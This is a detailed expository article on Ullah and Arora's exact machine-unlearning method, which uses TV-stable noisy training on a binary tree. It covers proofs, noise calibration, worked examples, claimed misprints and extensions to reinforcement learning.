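# Ullah and Arora's "From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning"

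## What exact unlearning requires and what the 2021 method left open

Machine unlearning is the problem of removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their personal data, but erasing a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Retraining from scratch without the record meets any reasonable standard of deletion, so researchers use it as the baseline for every faster method. However, each deletion then takes as much computation as the original training.

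Ullah and Arora's *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) gives a way to train a model and a matching way to delete a data point from it, so that the result has exactly the probability distribution that retraining without that point would have produced. The expected computation for a deletion is roughly a fraction ρ of that for retraining, where the operator picks ρ between 0 and 1 before training. A smaller ρ reduces the computation but makes the model less accurate. Ullah and Arora, both at Johns Hopkins University, had developed a method of this kind in 2021 with three colleagues at Adobe Research, and the 2023 paper mainly improves the tradeoff between computation and accuracy.

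### Exact and weak unlearning

Most training methods pick data in random order, and some add random noise, so two training runs on identical data end in different models. Because there is no single retrained model to match, the requirement has to compare the probability distribution of the model after a deletion with that of a retrained model.

Write A for the training algorithm. It takes a dataset S and returns a model together with metadata, meaning whatever the operator saves to make later deletions easier (old gradients, for example, or intermediate models). Write U for the unlearning algorithm, which takes the model, the metadata and the point z to delete, and returns a new model and new metadata. The pair satisfies **exact unlearning** if, for every dataset S, every point z and every event E that concerns the model and the metadata together,

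P[A(S without z) ∈ E] = P[U(A(S), z) ∈ E].

The left side describes a model trained without z, and the right side describes a model trained on z and then updated to delete it. **Weak unlearning** requires this equality only for the model, not the metadata.

The distinction matters because a saved gradient of someone's record is itself information about that person. Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, defend the stricter version on the ground that in the idealized case the adversary is the operator, who holds all the saved state. (Certified removal, a looser standard, tolerates a small difference between the two distributions.)

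### Why gradient descent is hard to undo

Ullah and Arora illustrate the difficulty with gradient descent, the workhorse of machine learning. Let the dataset hold n points z₁, …, zₙ, and let the model w be a list of d numbers. A loss function ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the model does on the point z. Starting from some w₁, each step computes the gradient of the average loss and moves the model a little way against it:

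wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/n) · [∇ℓ(wₜ; z₁) + … + ∇ℓ(wₜ; zₙ)],

where η is the step size. Now suppose that someone asks for the deletion of zₙ. The first step is easy to repair. If g₁ is the saved average gradient at w₁, then the average without zₙ is

g₁′ = (n·g₁ − ∇ℓ(w₁; zₙ)) / (n − 1).

With 60,000 points, this repair takes one gradient computation, compared with 59,999 for starting over. But the repaired gradient leads to a new second model, w₂′, which generally differs from w₂. Every gradient saved at the second step was computed at w₂, and the operator needs gradients at w₂′. Subtracting one term no longer helps, so the operator has to rerun the whole computation from the second step on.

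Ullah and Arora use the term adaptivity to mean that each query to the dataset depends on the answers to earlier queries. Correcting any single query takes little computation, but the correction can change the queries that follow, which then have to be recomputed. A fast method therefore has to correct a step without disturbing the steps after it.

### Keeping the old model after a deletion

Randomness can solve this problem because, if training is noisy enough, a run without zₙ could easily have produced the model that the operator already has. Four definitions make this precise.

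The **total variation (TV) distance** between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An algorithm is **ρ-TV stable** if adding or removing any one data point changes the distribution of its output by at most ρ in TV distance. A **coupling** of P and Q is a way to draw two samples jointly so that the first has distribution P and the second has distribution Q. In a **maximal coupling**, the two samples differ with the smallest possible probability, which a standard result shows is equal to the TV distance.

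Two coins illustrate this. Coin P lands heads with probability 0.5 and coin Q with probability 0.6, so their TV distance is 0.1. Suppose we have tossed P and now need a toss of Q. A fresh toss would differ from the old one half the time. Instead, we can keep the old result if it was heads, and if it was tails, keep it with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and otherwise change it to heads. The result is heads with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, as Q requires, and it differs from the old toss only one time in ten.

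For unlearning, P is the distribution of the output on the full dataset, and Q is the distribution on the dataset without the deleted point. The operator already has a draw from P. With a ρ-TV stable algorithm and a maximal coupling, that draw can also be used as a draw from Q with probability at least 1 − ρ. So a deletion can leave the model unchanged and still be exact, provided the operator has run the random check, because always keeping the model would give the wrong distribution.

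Ullah and colleagues also show that this is optimal under a simple measure in which a deletion counts as 1 if it changes the output and 0 if it doesn't. The lowest possible expected count is the TV distance. The hard part is building the coupling. Nobody knows at training time which point will be deleted, so stability has to hold for every point, and the check must take far less computation than retraining.

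### The 2021 method

The accuracy guarantees hold for losses that are convex, G-Lipschitz and H-smooth as functions of the model. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, so every local minimum is a global minimum. It is G-Lipschitz if moving the model by a distance r changes the loss by at most G·r, which limits how much any single data point can affect a gradient step. It is H-smooth if the same move changes the gradient by at most H·r. Logistic regression on bounded data satisfies all three conditions. The model must also lie in a convex set of diameter D.

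Excess empirical risk is how much the model's expected loss on the training data exceeds the lowest achievable loss. Excess population risk is the same difference on new data from the same source, and it is what a user of the model cares about. In general, no algorithm can reduce it below the order of 1/√n, because n training points give limited information about the source.

Training is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with added noise, a procedure that Ullah and colleagues took over from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what an output reveals about any one record. At each of T steps the algorithm

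1. draws a random minibatch of m points and computes their average gradient gₜ;
2. adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate, which gives a noisy gradient ξₜ;
3. moves the model against ξₜ, and saves the batch, the gradient, the noise and the model.

Setting σ = 8√T·G/(nρ) makes the procedure ρ-TV stable.

To delete a point, the unlearning algorithm goes through the saved steps in order, skipping those whose batch did not contain it. At each remaining step, it replaces the point with a random one from outside the batch and corrects the average gradient from gₜ to gₜ′, which takes two gradient computations. It then tests whether the old noisy gradient ξₜ can be reused as a draw centred on gₜ′. As with the coins, it keeps ξₜ with probability equal to the density of ξₜ around gₜ′ divided by its density around gₜ, capped at one. If ξₜ is kept, the method avoids the problem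 of adaptivity because the next model does not change, and neither do the saved gradients that depend on it.

At the first failure, the algorithm reflects ξₜ through the midpoint between the two centres, to gₜ + gₜ′ − ξₜ. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, the reflected value has the distribution needed to make up for the rejected cases. The algorithm takes the step with this value and retrains from there on the remaining data. Checking takes little computation because a given point appears in only about Tm/n batches on average. Insertions work in much the same way.

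### Where the factor √T comes from

The coupling is valid, so the unlearning is exact, but the coupling is not maximal. Ullah and colleagues prove that the probability of retraining over k requests is at most kρ√T/4, whereas a maximal coupling would reduce it to the order of kρ.

For one deletion, a batch contains the deleted point with probability m/n. When it does, the swap shifts the average gradient by at most 2G/m, which against noise of size σ gives a TV distance of at most G/(mσ). One step therefore fails with probability at most G/(nσ), and T steps with probability at most TG/(nσ), which is ρ√T/8 for the value of σ given above. For a fixed σ, the TV distance between two whole training runs grows only like √T, because noise that favours the old dataset at one step can offset noise that favours the new one at another. A check that stops at the first failure cannot use later steps to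 offset it. Ullah and colleagues call their coupling "near-maximal" in the abstract of the published version, which seems generous, since the gap between the failure probability and the TV distance widens with the length of training.

The gap costs accuracy. To bring the retraining rate back down to ρ, the operator has to train for a stability of ρ/√T, and that multiplies the noise by √T. Longer training then helps and hurts at once: it brings the optimization closer to the minimum while it raises the noise in every step. To soften the conflict, Ullah and colleagues use accelerated SGD, which needs fewer steps. Their main theorem states that for any ρ of at least 1/n there is a training and unlearning pair that

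- satisfies exact unlearning after every request in a stream of insertions and deletions;
- has excess empirical risk of at most the order of min{ GD/√(ρn), (H^(1/4)·G·D^(3/2)·√d/(ρn))^(4/5) };
- handles k requests in an expected time of order ρk times the training time (for ρ up to 1, and never less than order k).

The theorem assumes that the dataset stays between half and twice its original size. The term 1/√(ρn) comes from a simpler algorithm, ordinary minibatch SGD without noise, which draws only about ρn points during training. Most deleted points were therefore never used, and deleting one that was used triggers retraining from the first batch that contained it. The other term comes from noisy accelerated SGD and is smaller when d is below about (ρn)^(3/4).

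This example of the effect of √T uses n = 60,000, ρ = 0.1 and d = 100, with all constants set to one. A maximal coupling would give an error of √d/(ρn), about 0.0017, while the accelerated method gives 0.0060. Without acceleration, the exponent falls from 4/5 to 2/3 and the error is 0.014, slightly worse than the 0.013 of plain SGD on a tenth of the data. Ullah and Arora give the 2021 rate for excess population risk as 1/√n + (√d/(nρ))^(2/3), which their own method must improve on.

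Ullah and colleagues describe the theorem as a strict improvement over retraining, with two qualifications. The improvement holds only for error targets above the bound's value at ρ = 1; below that, the method is no better than retraining every time. The improvement is also in expected computation, so an unlucky deletion can still require a full training run.

### The MNIST experiment

Ullah and colleagues tested the version without acceleration on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a logistic regression model on 60,000 images for T = 200 steps with batches of 50, then requested 300 deletions of random points and 300 insertions of new ones, in random order. They repeated this ten times at each noise level, from σ = 0 to σ = 1.1 in steps of 0.005, and recorded test accuracy and the number of requests that triggered retraining.

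More noise meant fewer retrainings, as the theory predicts. At low noise, around σ = 0.1, accuracy fell less than the number of retrainings did. When a check failed, the algorithm restarted from the failed step, so it didn't have to repeat the earlier ones.

This is encouraging, though the settings suited the method. Two hundred batches of 50 make 10,000 draws from 60,000 points, so a given image has only about a 15% chance of ever entering a batch. Even without noise, about 92 of the 600 requests would trigger a retraining, and the others would require almost no computation. The model also has some 7,840 parameters (784 pixels for each of ten digits), and at that size the theorem's bounds, ignoring constants, are better for plain SGD than for noisy SGD at every ρ. The experiment shows that a little noise can save a meaningful amount of computation on a simple model, but it has little bearing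 on models trained with many passes over their data.

### What the 2021 paper left open

Ullah and colleagues list three gaps, one of which concerns stable training rather than deletion. Their best ρ-TV stable algorithms have an excess empirical risk of order min{1/√(ρn), √d/(ρn)}, while their general lower bound is only 1/(ρn). Either better algorithms exist or the lower bound is too weak, and in the preprint they lean towards the latter.

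Another open problem is to find an efficient maximal coupling, which would remove the factor √T. The simple procedure checks the whole run in a single test and, if it fails, retrains repeatedly until a new run passes its own test. But the rarer the first failure, the more attempts it takes to find a run that passes. These effects cancel, so the expected number of retrainings is one per deletion, the same as retraining every time. In 2023, Ullah and Arora instead changed the training algorithm, arranging its noisy sums in a binary tree so that each deletion requires checking far fewer of them.

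The last gap concerns losses that are not both smooth and convex. The unlearning procedure still works for these losses, even in deep neural networks, because it is exact as long as the training loss is a sum over data points. Bounding its running time also requires a limit on the size of each gradient, which an operator can impose by clipping. But Ullah and colleagues could not provide a theory of how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in deletion time with such losses.

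## How to train on a noisy tree and delete a point from it

In the 2021 method, every step whose batch contained the deleted point needs its own test, and each test raises the chance of retraining. Ullah and Arora's method needs far fewer tests because it changes how training uses the data.

### Training as a series of queries

They begin with a template that covers most iterative training methods. The algorithm starts from some model w₁, and at each step t it

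1. evaluates a query qₜ on the dataset, which gives an answer uₜ;
2. computes the next model wₜ₊₁ from uₜ and the earlier models, using a fixed update rule.

The query is adaptive because it may depend on all the models so far. The algorithm finally returns one model, such as the last one or the average of the models. In gradient descent, the query is the average gradient.

In this template, the data affect the models only through the answers. So if training adds noise to each answer, a deletion that changes none of the noisy answers also changes none of the models, as in the 2021 method.

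Ullah and Arora measure computation in queries. Evaluating a function on one data point counts as one query, so a full gradient on n points counts as n. The **relative unlearning complexity** is the expected number of queries for a deletion divided by the expected number for training, and they aim to bring it close to ρ. They point out that a method could have a low ratio merely because its training is slow. Their own training algorithms need only on the order of n queries, about as few as any algorithm that uses all the data.

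The type of query determines how many answers a deletion affects directly. A linear query is a sum over the whole dataset, as in gradient descent, so each point contributes to all T answers. Ullah and Arora show that the 2021 method works for any linear query whose answer one point can change only by a limited amount. The method therefore also applies to k-means clustering and to federated averaging, where many devices train a shared model and a deletion removes everything that one device contributed. The relative unlearning complexity is still of order ρ√T.

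### Prefix-sum queries and sensitivity

To avoid the factor √T, they turn to **prefix-sum queries**, which are running totals. Each step takes one new data point, computes a term from it, and adds the term to the previous total:

q₁ = p₁(w₁; z₁), and qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + pₜ(w₁, …, wₜ; zₜ) for t > 1.

The simplest example is the sequence of running totals z₁, z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ and so on. In training, the term added at step t can be the gradient of the loss on zₜ at the current model, so each total is the sum of all gradients so far. Training passes over the data once, so each point contributes a single term.

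The amount of noise depends on the **sensitivity** B, the most that adding or removing one data point can change a query's answer while the models stay fixed. If the loss is G-Lipschitz, no gradient is longer than G, so the running sum of gradients has sensitivity G.

A point contributes only one term, but that term stays in every later total. The first point therefore appears in all n totals, so independent noise added to each total would have to grow like √n to protect it. Adding noise to each term instead doesn't help, because a total of n terms then contains n separate noise values, whose sum also grows like √n. The binary tree mechanism, which researchers in differential privacy introduced in 2010 for publishing running counts, is a compromise between the two.

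### Training on the tree

The algorithm first shuffles the data and assigns each point to a leaf of a binary tree. Each node above the leaves holds the sum of the terms in the block of consecutive leaves below it. If n isn't a power of two, the algorithm fills the remaining leaves with dummy points that contribute nothing.

At step t, the algorithm

1. computes the term for the point in leaf t at the current model, and adds it to the leaf and to every block above it;
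2. adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per coordinate to the largest block that ends at leaf t;
3. adds up the noisy blocks that together cover leaves 1 to t, and uses this total to compute the next model;
4. saves the sums, the noisy values, the point and the model.

The table shows this for eight points, in the shuffled order that Ullah and Arora use in their diagram.

| Step | Point in the leaf | Block that receives noise | Blocks that make up the total |
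|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₇ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | z₂ | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | z₁ | 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | z₅ | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | z₄ | 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | z₃ | 5–6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | z₆ | 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | z₈ | 1–8 | 1–8 |

For the seventh total, the algorithm adds a block of four, a block of two and a single leaf. It reuses the noise it drew for the two blocks at steps 4 and 6, so only the noise on leaf 7 is new.

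Each point directly enters its own leaf and the blocks above it, which makes log₂ n + 1 nodes, or four in this example. Likewise, each total needs at most about log₂ n noisy blocks. With 65,536 points, the noise in a total must be about 256 times the noise in a single protected term under either simple scheme, but at most about 17 times under the tree.

The point z₄ indirectly influences everything after step 5, because the later terms depend on models that came after it. But this influence passes only through the noisy values, so if those all stay the same, nothing later has to change.

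### Deleting one of eight points

Suppose that someone asks for the deletion of z₄, which is in leaf 5. The unlearning algorithm fills the gap with the point in the last leaf, z₈:

1. It removes the last leaf and takes the old term of z₈ out of the sums above it.
2. At the model saved for step 5, it computes the term g that z₄ contributed and the term g′ that z₈ would have contributed in its place.
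3. It moves up from leaf 5 towards the root. In each block it replaces the sum u with u′ = u − g + g′. If the block has a saved noisy value r, it tests whether r can stay as the noisy version of u′.
4. At the first failure, it replaces r with its reflection, r′ = u + u′ − r, recomputes the model that depended on it, and retrains from there with fresh noise.

The tests are at leaf 5, block 5–6 and the root. Block 5–8 also contains the deleted point, but it has no noise of its own and needs only the corrected sum. (The root's noisy value matters only for the eighth total, which a run on seven real points never needs. An operator who discards that value can skip the third test.)

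The algorithm tests the nodes in the order in which training used their noisy values, so it never has to go back. If the test at leaf 5 fails, it retrains from leaf 6. If that test passes but the one at block 5–6 fails, it retrains from leaf 7, because that block first entered the total at step 6.

If all tests succeed, the deletion takes two queries, regardless of dataset size, and some arithmetic on about log n nodes. The run is now one step shorter, so an operator who publishes the last model would instead publish the one before it, which is already in the tree.

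The replacement would be wrong without the shuffle. If the data were in order of arrival, retraining without z₄ would move every later point forward by one place, whereas the algorithm moves only the last point. With a random order, both give the same distribution over orders. Each order of the remaining seven points can result from exactly eight original orders. In one of these, z₄ was in the last leaf. In each of the other seven, z₄ was in a different earlier leaf, and the point that now fills that leaf was in the last one. Each original order has probability 1/40,320, so each new order has probability 8/40,320 = 1/5,040, as in a fresh shuffle of seven points.

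Using the last point as the replacement also keeps the deletion fast. No later step used it, so removing it from its old place affects nothing else. Taking a replacement from the middle would leave another gap to fill.

### One test in numbers

Let the sum in a block be a single number that changes from u = 3 to u′ = 4, with noise of standard deviation σ = 10 and a saved noisy value r = 1. The test is the one from the 2021 method, so the probability of keeping r is the new density over the old:

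exp(−(1 − 4)²/200) / exp(−(1 − 3)²/200) = exp(−0.025) ≈ 0.975.

If the algorithm rejects r = 1, it replaces r with 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. The replacement is 2 above the new mean of 4, while r was 2 below the old mean of 3.

Above 3.5, the midpoint between the means, the new density is higher than the old one, so the algorithm always keeps the saved value. Below 3.5, the old distribution has slightly too many values, and the test rejects only the surplus. The algorithm reflects each rejected value across the midpoint, where the old distribution has too few values by the same amount, so the result is a true draw from the new distribution. Averaged over all possible saved values, the rejection rate is about 4%. This is the TV distance between the two Gaussians, so each single test is a maximal coupling.

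Anyone implementing the method should know that Ullah and Arora misprint three formulas, in the preprint and the published version alike:

- The acceptance ratio is upside down, with the old density over the new one.
- The reflection appears as u − u′ + r instead of u + u′ − r.
- The noise variance in the main theorem has ρ in the denominator, where the lemma behind it correctly has ρ².

In the example, the first two errors would make the algorithm always keep r = 1 and reject some values above 3.5, shifting them down by 1. The values after the deletion would then average slightly less than 3, when they should average 4. The third error makes the variance ten times too small at ρ = 0.1. Ullah and colleagues state the ratio and the reflection correctly in their 2021 paper.

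### The main theorem and its proof

With the variance corrected, Theorem 1 covers any prefix-sum queries of sensitivity B and sets the noise to

σ² = 64B² log²(n)/ρ².

"From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning" states that training is then ρ-TV stable, that the deletion procedure satisfies exact unlearning, and that the relative unlearning complexity is of order ρ up to logarithmic factors.

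The proof of stability uses differential privacy. Blocks at the same level of the tree share no points, so one data point can directly affect only one block per level, and the privacy loss adds up over about log n levels rather than all n steps. Ullah and Arora add it up using Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is easy to sum over successive noisy answers, and then convert the total into a bound on the TV distance. The bound applies to all the noisy values together, and therefore also to the final model, which is a function of them.

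For exactness, they fix the order of the points before and after the deletion and go through the nodes in the order in which training completed them. The claim is that the noisy values up to each node have the distribution that retraining would give. Suppose this holds up to some node. There are three possibilities for the next one:

- Retraining has already begun, so the algorithm draws the noisy value afresh from the correct distribution.
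- The block doesn't contain the deleted point. Its sum depends only on its own points and on earlier models, none of which has changed, so the saved noisy value is still correct.
- The block contains the deleted point, and the test and reflection turn the old draw into a correct new one.

The claim then holds for the next node too, and by induction for the whole tree. Averaging over the random order shows that the noisy values have the right distribution. The saved sums and models are functions of these values and the ordered data, so the metadata also have the right distribution, as exact unlearning requires.

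Retraining happens if any test fails. Each test fails with probability equal to the TV distance between the old and new distributions of the noisy value it checks, which is at most ρ because the whole tree is ρ-TV stable. A deletion involves about log n tests, so the probability of retraining is at most about ρ log n. Retraining takes at most n queries and a deletion without it takes two, so the expected number of queries per deletion is at most about ρn log n + 2.

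This bound is very loose. For n = 65,536 and ρ = 0.1, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1.6, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Calculating directly gives a much smaller one. The theorem sets σ to 1,280B, and swapping one point for another changes a sum by at most 2B, so each test fails with probability at most about 0.0006. At most 17 blocks contain the deleted point, so the chance of retraining is at most about 1%, and the theorem adds more noise than stability requires.

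The improvement over √T has the same source. If a data point enters k noisy values, the retraining probability is of order ρ√k, by the same reasoning that gave the factor √T for the 2021 method. For linear queries k is the number of steps T, but on the tree it is only about log₂ n + 1. In a run of 65,536 steps, √k falls from 256 to about 4. The tree procedure still stops at the first failure, so its coupling of the whole run isn't maximal either, but its gap from a maximal coupling hardly grows with the length of training.

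### Whether a better mechanism than the tree exists

A recent result shows that the tree is the best possible mechanism for private continual counting, a closely related task. Each of n people contributes a 0 or a 1, and the mechanism publishes all n running counts while protecting each person's contribution. The usual standard is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, under which changing one person's bit may raise the probability of any event from p to at most e^ε·p + δ. Ullah and colleagues note that ρ-TV stability implies this condition with ε = 0 and δ = ρ.

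With Gaussian noise and fixed ε and δ, the tree's expected largest error among the n counts is of order (log n)^(3/2). The best earlier lower bound was of order log n, so a better mechanism might have existed. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, rule this out by proving a lower bound of order (log n)^(3/2) for fixed ε below 1 and any sufficiently small fixed δ. The bound holds for every mechanism, even one given all the data in advance. They break the noise down along a binary tree and show that if too much of it were small, an attacker could estimate one person's bit too accurately for the mechanism to be private.

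The bound holds even when δ is a small constant, so it also applies to publishing all the counts in a ρ-TV stable way when ρ is small. It doesn't by itself determine how much noise a TV-stable training algorithm needs. The bound concerns the largest error in any count, but Bairaktari and colleagues describe the root mean squared error over all steps as more relevant to learning, and the best possible order for that error is log n. TV stability also restricts only the distribution of the final model, which might require less noise than publishing every total. But an algorithm that took advantage of this would need a different way to delete points, because the tests on the tree succeed only if each intermediate value has enough noise of its own.

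## How to choose the noise: accuracy against deletion cost

On the tree, a deletion takes about ρn gradient computations on average, up to logarithmic factors, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 8B log(n)/ρ. Halving ρ therefore halves the average number of gradient computations per deletion and doubles the noise.

How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on the training algorithm. Ullah and Arora pick two existing algorithms, one for smooth losses and one for non-smooth losses. Both use the data only through a running total.

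### Smooth losses

For convex losses that are G-Lipschitz and H-smooth, Ullah and Arora use variance-reduced Frank–Wolfe. At step t, this algorithm estimates the gradient, finds the point in the allowed set furthest in the opposite direction, and moves the model a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way there.

A gradient from one data point is too unreliable for this, so the estimate has to draw on earlier points as well. But their gradients come from older models and go out of date. The algorithm corrects for this by letting the point zᵢ contribute the term

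(i + 1)·∇ℓ(wᵢ; zᵢ) − i·∇ℓ(wᵢ₋₁; zᵢ) = ∇ℓ(wᵢ; zᵢ) + i·[∇ℓ(wᵢ; zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(wᵢ₋₁; zᵢ)].

The term in brackets is how much the gradient changed because of the last model update, and multiplying it by i updates the earlier terms. Dividing the total after t steps by t + 1 then gives an estimate of the gradient at the current model.

Each term uses one new data point, so the total is a prefix-sum query. The last move covered at most a fraction 1/i of the diameter D, so the bracket has length at most HD/i. The factor i cancels the 1/i, so each term has length at most G + HD, and the sensitivity does not grow during training.

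The noise in a total hardly grows over the run, while the number of terms does, so the noise in the average gradient shrinks like 1/t. Theorem 2 gives an excess population risk of order

(G + HD)·D·(1/√n + √d/(nρ)).

The first part is the statistical error that remains even without any noise. The second is the price of cheap deletion.

### Non-smooth losses

Some common losses, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, have kinks. For these, Ullah and Arora use dual averaging, which sums all gradients so far and sets the next model to w₀ − η · (sum of gradients), projected back onto the allowed set. The sum is again a prefix-sum query, with sensitivity G.

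Without smoothness, a small move can change the gradient abruptly, so the correction used in Frank–Wolfe is no longer available. The noise in the sum has length of about G√d/ρ and displaces every model by η times that length, which can raise the loss by G²η√d/ρ. A smaller step size η limits the damage but slows learning, which adds an error of about D²/(ηn). The best compromise gives the rate in Theorem 3:

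GD·(1/√n + d^(1/4)/√(nρ)).

The same compromise shows that the step size in the theorem is misprinted. Up to logarithms, it should be η = D√ρ/(G·d^(1/4)·√n), which shrinks as the noise grows. The printed formula has ρ and d^(1/4) on the wrong sides of the fraction, so more noise would lead to larger steps.

### Removing the dimension

Both rates get worse as the number of parameters d grows. Ullah and Arora avoid this for generalized linear models, where the loss depends on a data point's features x only through the inner product of x with the model. Logistic regression and support vector machines are examples. The method comes from work on differential privacy:

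1. Draw a random matrix Φ with k rows and d columns.
2. Replace each x by Φx, which has only k numbers.
3. Train on the shorter data with one of the two algorithms above.
4. Multiply the result by the transpose of Φ to get a model with d parameters.

The noise now has k dimensions instead of d, but the projection distorts inner products by an amount of order 1/√k. When the loss is smooth, this distortion raises it by only about 1/k, because near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the error. Balancing 1/k against the noise term √k/(nρ) gives k = (nρ)^(2/3) and an error of (nρ)^(−2/3), as in Theorem 4.

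With a non-smooth loss, the distortion adds 1/√k to the error, and the noise adds k^(1/4)/√(nρ). The two terms again balance at k = (nρ)^(2/3), which gives an error of (nρ)^(−1/3). The error in Theorem 5 is correct, but the value of k printed there, √(nρ), would give a larger error of (nρ)^(−1/4).

The noise formula in Theorem 4 also contains the length of the best model, which nobody knows before training, so the operator has to supply an upper bound. An underestimate would make retraining more frequent, but deletions would still be exact because, as Ullah and Arora point out, exactness doesn't require a limit on the sensitivity.

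### How small ρ can be

The table shows the four rates without constants or logarithms. The last two columns are for n = 1,000,000 and d = 100, where the statistical error 1/√n is 0.001.

| Loss | Training algorithm | Excess population risk | Value at ρ = 0.01 | Smallest ρ that keeps the order 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Variance-reduced Frank–Wolfe | 1/√n + √d/(nρ) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Non-smooth | Dual averaging | 1/√n + d^(1/4)/√(nρ) | 0.033 | none |
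| Smooth, generalized linear | Projection, then Frank–Wolfe | 1/√n + 1/(nρ)^(2/3) | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| Non-smooth, generalized linear | Projection, then dual averaging | 1/√n + 1/(nρ)^(1/3) | 0.047 | none |

For smooth losses, the noise term stays below the statistical error as long as ρ is at least √(d/n) = 0.01. At ρ = 0.01, a deletion takes on the order of 10,000 gradient computations instead of a million.

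The size of the improvement over the 2021 method depends on which of that method's rates is used. The population rate that Ullah and Arora quote has the exponent 2/3 and reaches the statistical error only at ρ ≈ 0.32, which makes the improvement about thirtyfold. The main theorem of the 2021 paper by Ullah and colleagues has the exponent 4/5, which gives ρ ≈ 0.056 and suggests an improvement of about sixfold. This second comparison is rough because the theorem bounds the error on the training data.

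For logistic regression, Ullah and Arora emphasize that ρ can fall to n^(−1/4) without loss of statistical accuracy, whatever the dimension. A deletion then takes about n^(3/4) gradients, or 32,000 for a million points. With only 100 parameters, the projection is unnecessary, since a deletion takes 10,000 gradients if the model is trained directly. The projection helps once d exceeds (nρ)^(2/3), which is 1,000 parameters here.

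For non-smooth losses, unlike smooth ones, reducing the computation needed for deletion always reduces accuracy under the paper's bounds. The dual averaging rate is the statistical error multiplied by d^(1/4)/√ρ, a factor greater than one for every ρ up to 1 if the model has more than one parameter. The projected version's rate also exceeds the statistical error, because (nρ)^(−1/3) is always larger than 1/√n. An operator who is free to choose the loss therefore has a reason to prefer logistic loss to hinge loss.

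### What the constants do

Ullah and Arora report no experiments, and their rates leave out large factors. The figures below come from applying their formulas to one case, with n = 2²⁰ (about a million), d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, and don't appear in the paper.

With logarithms to base 2, σ = 8B × 20/0.01 = 16,000B. The last total in training combines 20 noisy blocks, so its noise has length about 16,000B × √(20 × 100) ≈ 716,000B. Dividing by n leaves noise of about 0.7B in the final average gradient. No single term can be longer than B, so the last steps would mostly follow noise. The rate √d/(nρ) gives 0.001, so the constants and logarithms contribute a factor of about 700.

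Much of this noise is unnecessary. Deletion is exact at any noise level, so σ only needs to be large enough to make retraining rare. Each of the 20 or fewer tests fails with probability at most 2B/(√(2π)·σ). Setting σ = 1,600B keeps the total chance of retraining to at most 1% and reduces the noise in the final average gradient to 0.07B.

Even this is too cautious, because only half of the blocks above a randomly placed point have noise of their own. Averaged over the shuffle, a deletion involves ten tests. For a retraining probability p, the operator can therefore set

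σ = B·log₂(n)/(√(2π)·p).

For p = 0.01 this is about 800B, a twentieth of the theorem's value, and the noise in the final average gradient is about 0.03B.

*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) also uses much less noise. For a tree with T leaves, it proves ρ-TV stability with σ = B√(log₂ T)/(√2·ρ), where B is here the most that replacing one user's data can change a term. In the example, this is about 1/25 of the noise in the 2023 theorem, after adjusting for the different definitions of B, and the bound on the probability of retraining, ρ√(2 log₂ T), is 6%.

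Noise of 0.03B is still about 35 times the statistical scale of B/√n. The problem is worse earlier in training because, a tenth of the way through, the totals contain a tenth as many terms but similar noise. To reduce the final noise to B/√n, the operator would have to retrain after about a third of deletions. Retraining starts halfway through the data on average, so the average deletion would take about a sixth of the computation of full training. This saving is useful, but far smaller than the hundredfold saving you would expect from the rates.

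The method looks better on larger datasets because, at a fixed retraining probability p, the noise in the average gradient falls roughly like 1/n, while the statistical error falls like 1/√n. With a billion points and p = 0.01, the noise is only about twice B/√n.

### Training that doesn't fit the tree

Algorithms that rely on linear queries have to fall back on the 2021 method, whose deletion cost is of order ρ√T (Theorem 7). The noise level printed in the theorem doesn't depend on T, which must be an oversight, because that noise would give a deletion cost of order ρT. The standard deviation in the 2021 formula includes the missing factor of √T.

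In federated averaging, the linear query is the average of the devices' updates, and clipping those updates limits the sensitivity. For k-means clustering, Ullah and Arora use Lloyd's algorithm, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. Each mean is the ratio of two linear queries, the sum of the points and their number, so both need noise.

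Ullah and Arora do not prove an accuracy guarantee for either application. The factor √T is small for short runs, such as 25 rounds of Lloyd's algorithm, where it equals 5.

### Reinforcement learning

Nguyen-Tang and Arora apply the tree to a system that learns from a stream of users, such as a product recommender. Each user goes through one episode of H steps. At each step, the system observes one of S states and takes one of A actions according to its current policy. The learner needs only running counts of visited states, transitions and rewards, which are prefix sums. One episode changes at most 3H of these counts, so the sensitivity is of order √H regardless of the number of states.

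Because users arrive in a fixed order, the algorithm can't shuffle them. A deletion instead replaces the user with a fixed dummy user, and the result has exactly the same distribution as if the dummy had been there from the start. The tests and reflections on the tree are the same as in the 2023 method.

Accuracy here means low regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. Up to logarithms, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove a regret of at most

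H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^(2.5)·S²A/ρ.

Only the last term comes from the noise, and it doesn't grow with T. Ullah and Arora also prove that every ρ-TV stable learner has regret of at least order H√(SAT) + HSA/ρ, so some regret of order 1/ρ is unavoidable.

With ρ = √(HS³A/T), the noise leaves the order of the regret unchanged. For ten states, five actions and five steps, this ρ is 0.16 at a million users, and the bound on the retraining probability is about 100%, so it doesn't guarantee any saving in computation. At a hundred million users, ρ is 0.016 and the bound is 12%.

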